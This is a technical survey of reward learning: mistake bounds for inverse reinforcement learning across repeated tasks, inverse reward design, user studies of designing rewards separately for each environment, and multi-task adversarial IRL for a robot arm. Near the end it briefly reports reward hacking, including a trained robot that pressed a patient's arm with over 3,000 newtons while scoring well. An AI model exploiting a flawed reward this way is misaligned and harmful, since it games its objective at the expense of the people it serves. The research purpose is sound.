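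The tasks are also artificial, since people rarely choose between staying in one situation for ever and moving to a neutral one for ever. Amin and colleagues note that a slightly more complex proof works when *R* is zero and only the environment changes, but the learner must then be free to build almost any environment.

### When the tasks come from outside

Most learners cannot choose their tasks. In this version of the problem, tasks can come in any order, even one an adversary has chosen to cause as many mistakes as possible. The learner proposes a policy for each task. If the policy's value is more than ε below the best possible, the person objects and demonstrates the best policy, and this counts as one mistake. Otherwise the person does nothing, and the learner gets no new information.

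The learner treats θ\* as a point in *d*-dimensional space, where *d* is the number of states minus one or, if the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the number of features. The learner keeps an ellipsoid (an oval in *d* dimensions) that is certain to contain θ\*, and the agent acts as if its centre *c* were the true reward. Let *x* be the occupancy of the agent's policy, or its average features, and let *x*\* be the same quantity for the person's policy.

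Each mistake supplies two inequalities. The agent chose the best policy under *c*, so (*c* + *R*)·(*x*\* − *x*) ≤ 0. The person objected, so (θ\* + *R*)·(*x*\* − *x*) > ε. Subtracting one from the other eliminates *R*:

$$(\theta^* - c)\cdot(x^* - x) > \varepsilon$$

The true reward therefore lies on a known side of a plane through the centre. The learner discards the other half of the ellipsoid and fits the smallest possible ellipsoid around the remaining half. The new ellipsoid extends beyond that half, so its volume is more than half of the old one, but by a standard result from linear programming it is at most *e*<sup>−1/(2(*d*+1))</sup> times the old volume. Each mistake removes at least 8% of the volume with *d* = 5, and at least 4.4% with *d* = 10.

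This cannot go on for ever, because the learner never discards a reward close to the true one. Any discarded θ satisfies (θ − *c*)·(*x*\* − *x*) < 0, and hence (θ\* − θ)·(*x*\* − *x*) > ε. The absolute entries of *x*\* − *x* add up to at most 2, so θ must differ from θ\* by more than ε/2 in at least one coordinate. A region around θ\* that is large enough to hold a ball of radius ε/4 therefore survives every cut. The first ellipsoid is a ball of radius √*d*, which just encloses the cube of all rewards between −1 and 1. The volume can thus shrink by a factor of at most (4√*d*/ε)<sup>*d*</sup>. Dividing the logarithm of this factor by the smallest drop per mistake, 1/(2(*d*+1)), gives the limit on the number of mistakes:

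$$M \le 2d(d+1)\,\ln\frac{4\sqrt{d}}{\varepsilon}$$

For ε = 0.1, the limit is about 270 mistakes when *d* = 5 and about 1,065 when *d* = 10. A learner with 100 states and no features has *d* = 99 and a limit of about 118,500. These limits don't depend on the number or order of the tasks, so over 10,000 tasks, a learner with five features makes a mistake in at most about 2.7% of them.

Amin and colleagues prove that for every learner, some series of tasks causes Ω(*d* log(1/ε)) mistakes on average, meaning at least some constant times *d* log(1/ε). In their construction, each task contains one yes-or-no question about a single coordinate of θ\*, and the adversary sets *R* so that both answers are almost equally likely. The learner guesses wrong about half the time until the range for that coordinate has shrunk to about ε. The binary search uses the same questions, but a learner that designs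 its own tasks puts *d* of them into each task, while the adversary asks them one at a time.

For *d* = 10 and ε = 0.1, their proof guarantees only about 5 mistakes, far below the limit of 1,065. Much of this gap comes from the ellipsoid. In *Contextual Recommendations and Low-Regret Cutting-Plane Algorithms*, motivated by navigation and recommendation systems, Gollapudi, Guruganesh and colleagues (2021) used cuts through the centre of mass instead. In any dimension, such a cut leaves at most about 63% of a convex region (one without dents) on either side. Putting that figure into the argument above gives a limit of about 80 mistakes for *d* = 10. This method takes more computation because the learner has to keep track of every cut. In *Online Inverse Linear Optimization*, Sakaue, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2025) estimate that the computation per round grows at least as fast as *d*<sup>5</sup>*T*<sup>3</sup>,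 where *T* is the number of rounds.

### Few mistakes, but an unknown reward

In the binary search, ε is the largest error in any state's reward, whereas in the ellipsoid algorithm it is the largest loss in value that the person tolerates. If every state's reward is accurate to within ε, an agent that acts on those rewards loses at most 2ε per step in any task. To guarantee a loss of at most 0.1 per step, the learner therefore needs rewards accurate to within 0.05, which takes five tasks instead of four.

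The converse does not hold, because on muddy grass alone the agent soon stops making mistakes even though the learner hasn't separated the two penalties. The first dry field may come after 10,000 muddy ones and cause a new mistake. The limit on mistakes still holds, because it applies to their total number, whenever they occur. Amin and colleagues show that once no possible task could cause another mistake, the centre of the ellipsoid is within ε of θ\* in every coordinate. A long run without mistakes doesn't show that this condition has been met, since the tasks may have been alike.

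They also analyse a middle case, in which the environment is fixed and the learner chooses only *R*. How much it can learn then depends on how much the available policies differ. They put the features of all *K* policies into a matrix *X*, one column per policy, and subtract the average column from each. The diversity score, spread(*X*), is the *d*-th largest singular value of the result, which measures the variation between policies in the direction where they vary least. If the score is zero, some change in the weights affects every policy equally, and no choice of *R* can reveal it. If it is positive, there is a series of *O*(*d*² log(*d*/ε)) tasks after which no weight is wrong by more than

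$$\frac{\varepsilon\,\sqrt{(K-1)/2}}{\text{spread}(X)}$$

For example, suppose a field has three routes, each described by the shares of its length on mud and on grass. The first crosses neither (0, 0), and the second crosses muddy grass for half its length (0.5, 0.5). If the third is all dry grass (0, 1), the spread is 0.41, and ε = 0.1 guarantees both weights to within about 0.25. If the third is instead nearly the same as the second (0.45, 0.55), the spread is 0.05. The error bound is then 2, the full width of the range from −1 to 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing about the weights.

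This result shows what is possible but doesn't guarantee that it will happen. In the proof, *R* cancels the learner's current estimate, so all policies look equally good to the agent, and it happens to pick a bad one, which the person corrects. An agent that happened to pick a better policy would learn less.

### Total loss instead of the number of mistakes

The ellipsoid bound does not count losses below ε, however often they recur. An agent that loses 0.09 in each of 10,000 tasks makes no mistakes at ε = 0.1 but loses 900 in total. Research on online inverse linear optimisation, including work by Gollapudi and colleagues, bounds the total loss. In this setting, the person reveals her best choice in every round, even if the agent's choice was nearly as good.

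Gollapudi and colleagues bounded the total loss by *O*(*d* log *T*), which grows slowly with the number of rounds *T*, and proved another bound that doesn't grow with *T* but is exponential in *d*. *Multiscale Reward Hedging from Correct Demonstrations* (Dewasurendra, 2026) reduced the total to *O*(*d*) for any number of rounds. Its method also covers rewards that aren't weighted sums, including some neural networks, but the computation it needs grows very quickly with *d*. *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) achieved the same order for weighted sums with only about *d*² operations per round.

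*Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights* (Sakaue, 2026) then proved a bound on the expected total proportional to √*d*, which no method can beat by more than a constant factor. The constant in this bound is 2<sup>21</sup>, or about two million. *Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization* (2026) gives the constant in the bound by Cai and colleagues as 6√3, or about 10, for a closely related game. Sakaue's bound is therefore smaller only with billions of features, although he did not try to optimise the constant.

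A limit *B* on the total loss also limits the number of serious mistakes, because at most *B*/ε tasks can each have a loss above ε. This doesn't limit the number of tiny errors, and Sakaue doesn't claim that they ever stop.

### What the person has to get right

Every cut relies on the person's demonstration being optimal. Suppose that in the binary search above, she leaves by mistake in the first task. The learner then confines θ\*(*s*) to the range from −1 to 0. Even if she answers correctly from then on, the estimate after four tasks is −0.0625, and further tasks can never bring it within 0.3 of the true value. The ellipsoid algorithm has the same weakness. *Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Regret in Online Convex Optimization and Applications to Contextual Search* (2026) points out that a suboptimal choice can lead the learner to discard the half that contains the true reward.

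Methods that adjust their estimate gradually tolerate such errors better. Sakaue and colleagues bound the agent's total loss, relative to the person's actual choices, by *O*(*d* ln *T* + √(Δ *d* ln *T*)), where Δ is the person's own total loss from imperfect choices. If she loses 0.01 per round, Δ grows in proportion to *T*, but the bound grows more slowly, so the agent's average loss per round goes to zero. Her own losses must be added to get the agent's loss relative to the best possible choices. The bound by Cai and colleagues also holds when choices are imperfect, as long as each one is at least as good as the agent's recommendation. This condition is more realistic, since a person can often improve on a suggestion without finding the best answer.

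A person also usually shows one path rather than a complete policy. Amin and colleagues therefore have her take over in the state where the agent took a bad action, because she might never reach it if she started afresh. One path is a noisy sample of her policy, so the learner averages a batch of corrections before each cut to the set of candidate reward functions. The limit on mistakes then grows roughly as *d*²/ε², where the extra factor 1/ε² is 100 at ε = 0.1.

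Using ten known features instead of 99 free state rewards reduces *d*, which cuts the limit from about 118,500 to 1,065. But the proof assumes that some set of weights on those features gives the true reward. If the walker also avoids nettles and no feature records them, her detours make other features look undesirable, and the learner may discard the correct weight for grass. The weights must also stay the same. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Contextual MDPs* (2019) relaxes this requirement by letting them depend on a known context. The ellipsoid argument still limits the number of updates, but the learner has to observe whatever changes the person's preferences.

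The person must also notice every loss above ε. Amin and colleagues defend this by saying that she only has to give a yes-or-no signal, and that a flaw she doesn't notice arguably isn't a mistake. This seems fair for a slightly awkward route, but not for damage that appears later or out of her sight. A missed mistake doesn't corrupt the ellipsoid, because the learner makes no cut, but it can recur any number of times, and the limit doesn't include these repeats. Strictness is a much smaller problem, since objecting to every loss above 0.01 instead of 0.1 raises the limit for five features only from 270 to about 408.

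### Several environments without a known task reward

In the results on two environments by Cao and colleagues and Rolland and colleagues, a known number λ sets how much the demonstrator varies her actions. If π(*a*|*s*) is the probability that she takes action *a* in state *s*, her reward must have the form

$$r(s,a) = \lambda \ln \pi(a|s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s'|s,a)\,v(s')$$

where *T* gives the probabilities of the next state and *v*(*s*) is the long-run value of being in state *s*, which one environment leaves open. A second environment helps because it changes where actions lead but not what they pay. Cao and colleagues show that a change in the discount factor can do the same, for example when the learner observes a patient person and an impatient one with the same reward. Rolland and colleagues confirmed this in their grid of 100 squares, where they recovered the reward up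 to a constant without changing the dynamics at all. If the reward depends only on the state, one environment can be enough, provided the actions have sufficiently varied effects.

Two environments suffice here, whereas the binary search needs more tasks for more accuracy, because Cao and colleagues assume that the learner knows the exact probability of each of the demonstrator's actions. These probabilities show how strongly the demonstrator prefers one action to another, not just which one she prefers. In practice the learner has to estimate them, which may take thousands of demonstrations even with only two environments. Cao and colleagues add that the environments must differ enough to make the equations stable, since otherwise small errors in the estimates become large errors in the reward.

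Known features help here too. Rolland and colleagues tested a 400-state model of a firm that chooses how much to invest while its productivity fluctuates at random. Identifying the reward up to a constant requires a rank of 799, but two versions of the model with different amounts of fluctuation gave only 552. When the researchers used the same data but assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, remaining capital and investment, the corresponding test for known features reached the full rank of 803, and they recovered the reward exactly.

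Without a second environment or such an assumption, there are few guarantees. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that for a wide class of models of behaviour, a reward learned under one discount factor has no guarantee under another. However, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a condition under which a reward learned from one expert carries over to slightly different dynamics. They also give an algorithm that learns from a finite number of demonstrations by several experts.

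In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) study a learner that chooses an environment from a fixed list for each round of demonstrations. After *n* rounds, the largest loss in any environment on the list is of the order of 1/*n*, ignoring logarithmic factors, however long the list is. The error in the weights shrinks more slowly, roughly as 1/√*n*, but near the true weights the loss depends on the square of that error. The binary search is far faster, halving the error with each task, but only because it assumes perfect answers.

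Villin and colleagues' guarantee applies only after a warm-up in which the learner visits every environment on the list in turn, and their upper bound on the warm-up's length does grow with the list. They assume that the features and the level of randomness in the expert's choices are known, and show that assuming the wrong level adds an error proportional to the expert's suboptimality. For an environment that isn't on the list, the loss falls at the same rate, but towards a limit that may be above zero. This could happen for a dry field if every field on the list had mud only on grass.

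## People designing rewards across three to nine training environments

The learners described so far worked from a person's actions or choices, but many engineers write the reward themselves. They set the weights, watch how the robot behaves in a few training environments, and adjust the weights until it behaves well. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 experts, and 92% said they had designed their most recent reward by trial and error. A reward written this way has the same weakness as a learned one, because it has only had to work in the environments the designer tried.

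### A written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed that a robot should treat a written reward as evidence about what the designer wants. In the paper's example, Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly while staying off the grass. Her training map has dirt and grass but no lava, so the weight her reward gives lava doesn't affect the behaviour she checks. The robot may later drive through lava if it takes her reward literally. But if it knows which map she used, it can work out that a heavy penalty for lava would have led to the same behaviour there, so she may well have wanted that penalty.

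To make this precise, they model a designer who usually, but not always, writes a reward that works in the training environment. If *w*\* is the true set of weights and *M* the training environment, the probability that she writes the weights *w̃* is

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, M) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, w^{*\top}\tilde\phi\right)$$

Here φ̃ is the feature totals that the robot collects on average in *M* when it follows *w̃*, so the product is the true reward of that behaviour. The number β sets how good a designer the robot assumes she is. At β = 0 she writes weights at random. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward:

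$$P(w^* \mid \tilde w, M) \propto \frac{\exp\left(\beta\, w^{*\top}\tilde\phi\right)}{Z(w^*)}\,P(w^*)$$

*P*(*w*\*) is the probability before seeing what she wrote, and *Z*(*w*\*) adds up the same exponential over every reward she could have written.

Suppose a designer is writing a reward for a robot in the muddy field. The robot can take a clean 10-minute route or a 6-minute route across two patches of muddy grass. Each minute carries a penalty of 1. There are three equally likely candidates for the other penalties: 3 per mud patch, 3 per grass patch, or none for either. The true reward penalises mud, but she writes the one that penalises grass. The robot still takes the clean route, as she wanted.

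If mud or grass carries a penalty of 3, the clean route is worth −10 and the short one −12. Two of the three rewards she could write lead to the clean route, so with β = 1 she writes the grass penalty with probability 1/(2 + *e*<sup>−2</sup>), or 0.47. If neither carries a penalty, the short route is worth −6 and the probability falls to 1/(2 + *e*<sup>4</sup>), or 0.02. Although she wrote the grass penalty, the robot therefore gives 49% each to the mud penalty and the grass penalty, and 2% to no penalty.

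With realistic rewards, *Z* is hard to compute, because each reward the designer could have written requires solving a new planning problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximated it in two ways. In one, they used a random sample of rewards. In the other, they worked out how the robot would behave in the training environment under the written reward, treated that behaviour as β demonstrations, and ran ordinary inverse reinforcement learning on them.

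### What caution costs

The robot still has to use these probabilities to choose a route. In the field of dry grass, the short route has an average penalty of about 9 across the three candidates, while the long route always has a penalty of 10, so a robot that plans with the average takes the short route. A risk-averse robot compares the worst cases and takes the long route, because the short route's penalty could be 12. Grass in fact carries no penalty, so the risk-averse robot does 4 worse than if it had taken the short route.

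Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used risk-averse planning. They sampled rewards from the robot's probability distribution over rewards and chose the path with the best result under the least favourable reward in the sample. Taking the worst case separately at each step worked better than taking it once for the whole path. With the per-step method, a single sampled reward only has to contain the worst value for one type of terrain, not all of them at once.

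Worst-case planning also needs a reference point. If the designer encodes one action with all its features at zero, that action is worth zero under every reward, and the robot picks it unless the alternative is better under every reward in the sample. The choice of zero is usually arbitrary, so the researchers tried measuring rewards relative to three different reference points. The average feature totals from the training environment worked best.

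They tested the method on simulated grid maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and lava covered 5% of the test maps. When the robot had a separate feature for each terrain, it reliably avoided the lava. In a second problem, two sensors agreed about every terrain in training, but one registered lava as the target. The robot still went to a target that both sensors recognised.

In a harder version, no feature identified lava. The robot saw 50 raw measurements per square, and the researchers fitted a reward to 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and target. The robot still avoided lava, because some rewards that fitted the training behaviour penalised lava's unusual measurements. Results were worse when a classifier labelled each square as dirt, grass or target. A robot that took the written reward literally was then fairly likely to find some lava labelled as a target. Inverse reward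 design also did worse with these labels, because it inferred rewards from behaviour planned on them. The labels are not a linear function of the raw measurements, so it was harder to find rewards that matched this behaviour and to work out how uncertain they were.

The researchers simulated the designer in all these tests. They also point out that a risk-averse robot avoids anything unfamiliar, even something valuable like a pot of gold. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) also trains for a set of plausible rewards, but includes a reward if it correlates well enough with the true one.

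### A separate reward for each environment

With several training environments, a designer normally looks for one reward that works in all of them. This is joint design, and it can be frustrating, because a change that fixes the behaviour in one environment often breaks it in another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let the designer write a separate reward for each environment, which they call independent design. The computer then combines the rewards by multiplying their probabilities:

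$$P(w^* \mid \tilde w_1,\ldots,\tilde w_N) \propto P(w^*)\prod_{i=1}^{N} P(\tilde w_i \mid w^*, M_i)$$

This assumes that the designer's mistakes in one environment are independent of her mistakes in the others. The robot plans with the average of the resulting rewards, without any extra caution.

In the muddy field, the designer wrote a penalty of 3 for grass. Suppose she writes a reward for the field of dry grass with both penalties set to zero, which correctly sends the robot along the short route. Neither reward works in both fields. Combining them gives the following probabilities.

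| Possible true reward | After the muddy field | After both fields |
|---|---|---|
| Mud 3, grass 0 | 49% | 80% |
| Mud 0, grass 3 | 49% | 17% |
| Mud 0, grass 0 | 2% | 3% |

The most likely reward is the true one, which she never wrote. With the average reward, about 2.4 for mud and 0.5 for grass, the robot takes the right route in both fields and in a third, where the short route crosses two patches of bare mud. After the muddy field alone, the average would have been about 1.5 for each, and the robot would have taken the wrong route in the third field.

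### Comparing the two methods with people

Ratner and colleagues first compared the methods in grid worlds with five types of terrain. They recruited 30 people online, and each person designed rewards both ways for the same five worlds, using sliders to set the weights. None of the five worlds contained every terrain. The researchers wrote the true reward, showed each person the path it produced, and asked for a reward that would reproduce that path. They then measured regret in 100 new, randomly generated worlds.

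Separate design led to significantly less regret than joint design and took significantly less time. People also found it much easier to use, giving it an average rating of 5.49 compared with 2.35. Everyone did the separate designs first, so practice should have helped joint design, although tiredness could have hurt it.

In a second study, 60 people set weights for a simulated robot arm that had to move around obstacles. The four features were the arm's distances from a person's head, the person's torso, a vase and a table. This time the researchers varied the order of the two methods. Separate design again gave less regret, took less time and was easier to use. Across the two studies, it reduced test regret by an average of 69.8% and design time by 51.4%.

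Separate design has an advantage because it uses Bayesian inference and ordinary joint design doesn't. To check whether this explained the result, Ratner and colleagues also applied the inference to the joint rewards, treating each one as if the person had written it separately for every environment. In the grid worlds this reduced the regret of joint design, but separate design still had significantly less regret, and the same was true for the robot arm.

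The formula helps explain the remaining gap, because a written reward affects the probabilities only through the behaviour it produces in its own environment. If a person found one reward that gave the right path in all five worlds, the inference would reach the same result as it would from five separate rewards that each did so in their own world. Apart from sampling error, separate design can therefore do better only because people get the training behaviour right more often when they work on one environment at a time.

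Separate design should help most when each environment is simple but the whole set is hard. Another study varied how many of the five terrains each grid world contained. Separate design tended to do better when each world had three or four. The methods did about equally well with two terrains, where the trade-offs were easy either way, and with all five, where people had to set every weight in every world. The clearest differences were in ease of use. The differences in time and regret were not significant after a strict correction for 28 comparisons, but were significant in the comparisons the researchers had planned in advance.

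### From three to nine environments

Ratner and colleagues then tested sets of 3, 5, 7 and 9 grid worlds with 80 people, 20 for each set size. They started from the original five worlds and randomly removed some or added new ones, avoiding sets that looked trivially easy. Each person again used both methods. The table gives the statistical test results, where *p* is the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no real effect.

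| Measure | Separate compared with joint design | Effect of more environments |
|---|---|---|
| Test regret | Lower overall (*p* < 0.01) | No test given |
| Design time | Not significantly different with 3, 7 or 9 | Longer (*p* < 0.01) |
| Ease of use | Higher overall (*p* < 0.0001) | No test given |

Their graph shows that separate design kept its advantages over joint design in regret and ease of use as the number of environments grew, but its time advantage shrank. It saved the most time when there were five environments.

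This supports using separate design for sets of three to nine environments, but it doesn't show that nine environments produce a better reward than three. Separate design could have lower regret at every size even if regret didn't change with the number of environments. Ratner and colleagues write that this number influenced many of their measures, but they report a test of that influence only for design time. The environments themselves also changed along with the number, so even a clear fall in regret might have come from which environments they added rather than how many.

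A simple model of the search suggests that joint design should get much harder as environments are added. Suppose half of all slider settings work in each environment, and each new environment rules out half of the settings that work in all the earlier ones. For five environments, a person trying settings at random needs an average of 10 tries to find a separate setting for each, but 32 to find one that works in all five. For three environments the averages are 6 and 8, and for nine they are 18 and 512.

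The measured times don't follow this pattern, since the difference was not significant with seven or nine environments. People don't choose settings at random, and they can stop before their reward works everywhere. Stopping early would save time in joint design but increase its regret. This would fit the results, but the study doesn't test this explanation.

### Why harder environments tell the learner more

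The number of environments may matter less than how many settings of the reward weights each one rules out. Ratner and colleagues measured this with the feasible reward set, which in their grid worlds contains all the weight settings that reproduce the target path exactly. They sampled sets of five worlds and sorted them by the average size of the individual worlds' feasible sets and by the size of the intersection, which contains the settings that work in all five worlds. They then picked one set of worlds for each of the four combinations of large and small, and 20 people designed rewards for each.

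People spent less time on worlds with large feasible sets, as one would expect, because more of the slider settings work in them. But worlds with small feasible sets led to significantly lower test regret (*p* < 0.0001), and so did groups of worlds whose feasible sets had a small intersection (*p* < 0.01). Regret was highest when the feasible sets and their intersection were both large, and lowest when both were small.

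When fewer reward settings reproduce the target path, a person takes longer to find one, but finding it rules out more of the others. It rules out 50% of settings if half reproduce the path, and 99% if only 1% do. The true reward is among the settings that remain, so when fewer remain, the learner's estimate is more likely to be close to it and to give the right behaviour in a new world.

The intersection of the feasible sets matters because environments can rule out the same rewards. Five environments that each rule out a different half, as in the search model, leave about 3% of all settings, while five that all rule out the same half leave 50%, no better than a single environment. The average feasible-set size is the same in both cases, so only the intersection shows the difference.

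The size of the feasible set alone can still be misleading. If all the training fields had mud only on grass, even a small set could include both a reward that doesn't penalise grass and one that doesn't penalise mud, as with the walker. The grid-world tests were less prone to this problem because the test worlds arranged terrains randomly and the training worlds had different mixes of those terrains.

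Separate design lowered regret significantly when the feasible sets were large, but the improvement was smaller and not significant when they were small. Very few settings work in an environment with a small feasible set, so it is hard to design for even on its own.

These results come from 80 people but only four sets of worlds. The tests for feasible-set size account for differences between people, but not for how the results might vary with other sets of worlds of the same kind. The average size of the individual feasible sets had a clearer effect on regret than their intersection did, even though only the intersection would affect the final estimate if designers made no mistakes and the learner trusted them completely. Designers do make mistakes, which could explain this result, but so could some other difference between the four sets of worlds.

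Across these follow-up studies, separate design reduced regret by 43.6% and time by 25.7% on average, less than in the two main studies. Ratner and colleagues are also more cautious in the conference proceedings abstract than in the full paper, writing that separate design "compares favorably with" joint design and works best when the problem divides into simpler parts.

### Designing without seeing the right answer

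Participants in all these studies could see the path they had to reproduce. Real designers have to decide what good behaviour looks like and notice when the robot falls short of it. Ratner and colleagues showed the path so that differences of opinion about the task wouldn't affect the results, and they list this as a limitation. The participants also had every feature the true reward depended on, whereas a real designer may leave one out.

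Booth and colleagues gave 30 experts more freedom, letting them choose a learning algorithm, its settings and a reward for an agent in a small grid world. The agent had to eat as often as possible but could eat only when it wasn't thirsty. The reward had four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Of the 30 experts, 53% wrote a reward whose best policy differed significantly from the intended one. For example, if the reward for being hungry but not thirsty is at least as high as the reward for either state without hunger, the agent gets the most reward by staying at the water and drinking. Many experts had rated how good each state was, whereas the algorithm adds up rewards over time.

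Most (68%) also wrote rewards overfitted to their own algorithm or settings, so a reward can fail to carry over even when the environment stays the same. Booth and colleagues regard their findings as support for treating written rewards as evidence. But the findings also conflict with the formula used to do this, which assumes that the designer's mistakes are random and that her reward usually works in the training environment. The experts shared a systematic mistake, and many of their rewards encoded the wrong behaviour in the environment they were designed for.

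Other studies have tried to help designers who have no target path. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021), 14 robotics experts wrote rewards for their own preferred driving style while the computer proposed new environments. The researchers could not measure regret without a true reward to compare against, so they counted faults such as collisions and driving off the road.

Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, asked 11 practitioners to set eight reward weights for a simulated moon lander. Each saw 15 pairs of video clips and was told which clip in each pair a domain expert preferred. Six of them also saw a score from −1 to 1 for how well their current weights agreed with those preferences. Agents trained on the final rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time in the group with the score and 20% in the group without it.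 The difference was significant, but with so few people its size is very uncertain. Even with the score, practitioners changed the weights 44 times on average for a single environment.

If a written reward fails in training, the designer can also correct it using comparisons. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) keep the written reward and learn a correction to add to it. In each round, they train an agent on the current reward and collect preferences between its behaviour and a reference policy's behaviour. The reference policy need not be good. They penalise corrections wherever the written reward already agrees with the preferences. Where it disagrees, they favour lowering the reward of the worse behaviour over raising the reward of the better one.

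In simulations of traffic, pandemic policy, insulin treatment and a small grid world, repairing the reward matched or beat the other methods the researchers tested, including learning a reward from scratch. The repaired rewards also worked when the researchers trained new agents from different random starting points, but in the insulin task, performance eventually fell as training continued. The researchers simulated the preferences and did not study how the number of training environments affects the result.

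Language models can now do much of the trial and error in reward design. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which a language model writes a reward as computer code, trains an agent on it, and revises the code based on the results. On a set of tasks for simulated humanoid robots, nine of 67 policies achieved at least 75% of the benchmark score, but two of the researchers watched the trained agents and judged the movements of all nine unnatural. In another task, a robot that scored well at scratching a patient's itch pressed on the patient's arm with a force of over 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. These systems design a reward for one task at a time, so their scores don't show how well a single reward would work across several environments.

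## Robot-arm rewards learned from one task and from several

Glazer, Navon and colleagues (2024), in *Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward*, applied the retraining test to a simulated robot arm. When they learned a reward from a single task, a new agent trained on it from scratch failed to behave as intended even in that task, but a reward learned from six tasks worked in a task they had left out.

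### A known goal and an unknown shared reward

Glazer and colleagues split the reward into two parts. For a household robot, one part might record whether the rubbish is in the bin. The other part covers what the owner wants during every chore, such as handling fragile objects carefully, saving electricity and closing cupboard doors. They call this the common-sense reward. They assume that an engineer can write the task part, so the learner only has to find the shared part. In task *t*, the full reward is

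$$r_t = \bar r_t + r_{\text{CS}}$$

where the first term is the known task reward and the second is the shared one. Amin and colleagues' theory of repeated tasks has the same structure.

The experiments use Meta-World, a benchmark in which a simulated arm performs tasks such as closing a drawer or pressing a button. Each task comes with different targets, such as different drawer positions. *To Retain or to Adapt?* (2026) describes the arm's action as four numbers between −1 and 1, which control the hand's movement and the gripper.

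Meta-World has no common-sense reward, so Glazer and colleagues wrote two simple ones and tested them separately. One penalises the hand for moving faster or slower than a target speed of 0.8. The other penalises actions whose size differs from 3, where size is the sum of the absolute values of the action's four numbers and can be at most 4. Neither reward depends on the task. The researchers trained expert agents on the task reward plus one of these rewards, recorded their behaviour, and gave the learner the recordings but not the common-sense reward.

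### How adversarial IRL learns a reward

Glazer and colleagues built on adversarial IRL, which Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) introduced in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. It trains a policy together with a discriminator, a classifier that estimates the probability that a step came from the expert rather than from the policy. The discriminator has a fixed form:

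$$D = \frac{e^{f}}{e^{f}+\pi(a|s)}$$

Here π(*a*|*s*) is the probability that the current policy takes action *a* in state *s*, and *f* is a neural network. Training the discriminator changes only *f*.

In each round, the system records the policy's steps in the environment and trains the discriminator on a mixture of these and the expert's steps. It then trains the policy briefly on the reward ln *D* − ln(1 − *D*), which simplifies to *f* − ln π. This reward is positive for any action that the discriminator gives a more than even chance of being the expert's.

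Suppose that in some state the expert goes left 60% of the time and right 40%, while the policy goes left 20% and right 80%. If both visit the state equally often, the best discriminator gives a 75% chance that a step left came from the expert and a 33% chance that a step right did. The rewards are then 1.10 for left and −0.69 for right, so the policy learns to go left more often. Once it also goes left 60% of the time, the discriminator gives 50% for both actions and both rewards are zero. But *f* is still higher for left (ln 0.6) than for right (ln 0.4), so a new agent could in principle learn the expert's behaviour from *f* alone.

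An *f* of this kind rewards the agent for copying the expert's choice in each state, which is wrong if the environment changes so that going left leads somewhere else. Fu and colleagues therefore split *f* into two networks:

$$f = g(s) + \gamma\,h(s') - h(s)$$

The network *g* represents the reward for a state, and *h* represents how promising the state is, which depends on the training environment's dynamics. The discount factor is γ. After training, *g* is kept and *h* is discarded. If the true reward depends only on the state, and an action taken in a given state always has the same outcome, *g* can recover the true reward up to a constant, provided the environment's states are sufficiently connected. In tests, new agents trained on *g* behaved well even in environments with very different dynamics.

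They also proved that a reward that leads to the right behaviour under all possible dynamics can depend only on the state. This rules out the action-size reward, which depends entirely on the action. Glazer and colleagues let *f* depend on the state, the action and the next state, and used additional tasks to try to make it transfer.

### One reward network with a separate policy for each task

With several tasks, each task has its own policy π<sub>*t*</sub>, but all of them share one network *f*. The discriminator for task *t* is

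$$D_t = \frac{e^{f+\bar r_t}}{e^{f+\bar r_t}+\pi_t(a|s)}$$

The formula already includes the known task reward, so *f* only has to account for what that reward leaves unexplained. For each task in turn, the system updates the discriminator 10 times using that task's demonstrations, then updates that task's policy 20 times. Every task changes the same *f*, so a change that helps the discriminator in one task but makes it worse in another tends not to last.

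At the start *f* was random, and adding it to the task reward made the policies worse at their tasks. Glazer and colleagues therefore multiplied *f* by the share of the maximum task reward that the policy was earning. A policy earning 30% of the maximum got 30% of the learned reward. When they later trained a new agent with the finished *f*, they added it at full weight from the beginning.

### From one task to six

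The first experiment used one task, reaching past a wall, with one target and 60,000 demonstrations. The policy that trained alongside the reward reached the desired speed and, in a separate run, the desired action size. The researchers then froze the learned reward and trained a new agent on it, together with the known task reward. The new agent completed the task but didn't reach the desired speed or action size, even though the task and target were the same. Two other tasks gave similar results. In the speed experiment, the correlation between the learned and the true shared reward was only 0.18, an error that the first policy's behaviour did not reveal.

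In the second experiment, each reward came from one task with five different targets and 10,000 demonstrations per target, slightly fewer in total than before. New agents now did well on new targets in the same task but badly in other tasks. The third experiment used six tasks with five targets each and tested the reward in a task outside the training set. The table gives the new agents' average speed and action size as a fraction of the desired value.

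| Reward used to train the new agent | Where it trained | Speed | Action size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from one task, five targets | Same task, new targets | 0.82–0.93 | 0.90–0.92 |
| Learned from one task, five targets | Other tasks | 0.20–0.50 | 0.43–0.63 |
| Learned from six tasks, five targets each | Unseen task | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Task reward only | Unseen task | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Task reward and true shared reward | Unseen task | 1.01 | 0.98 |

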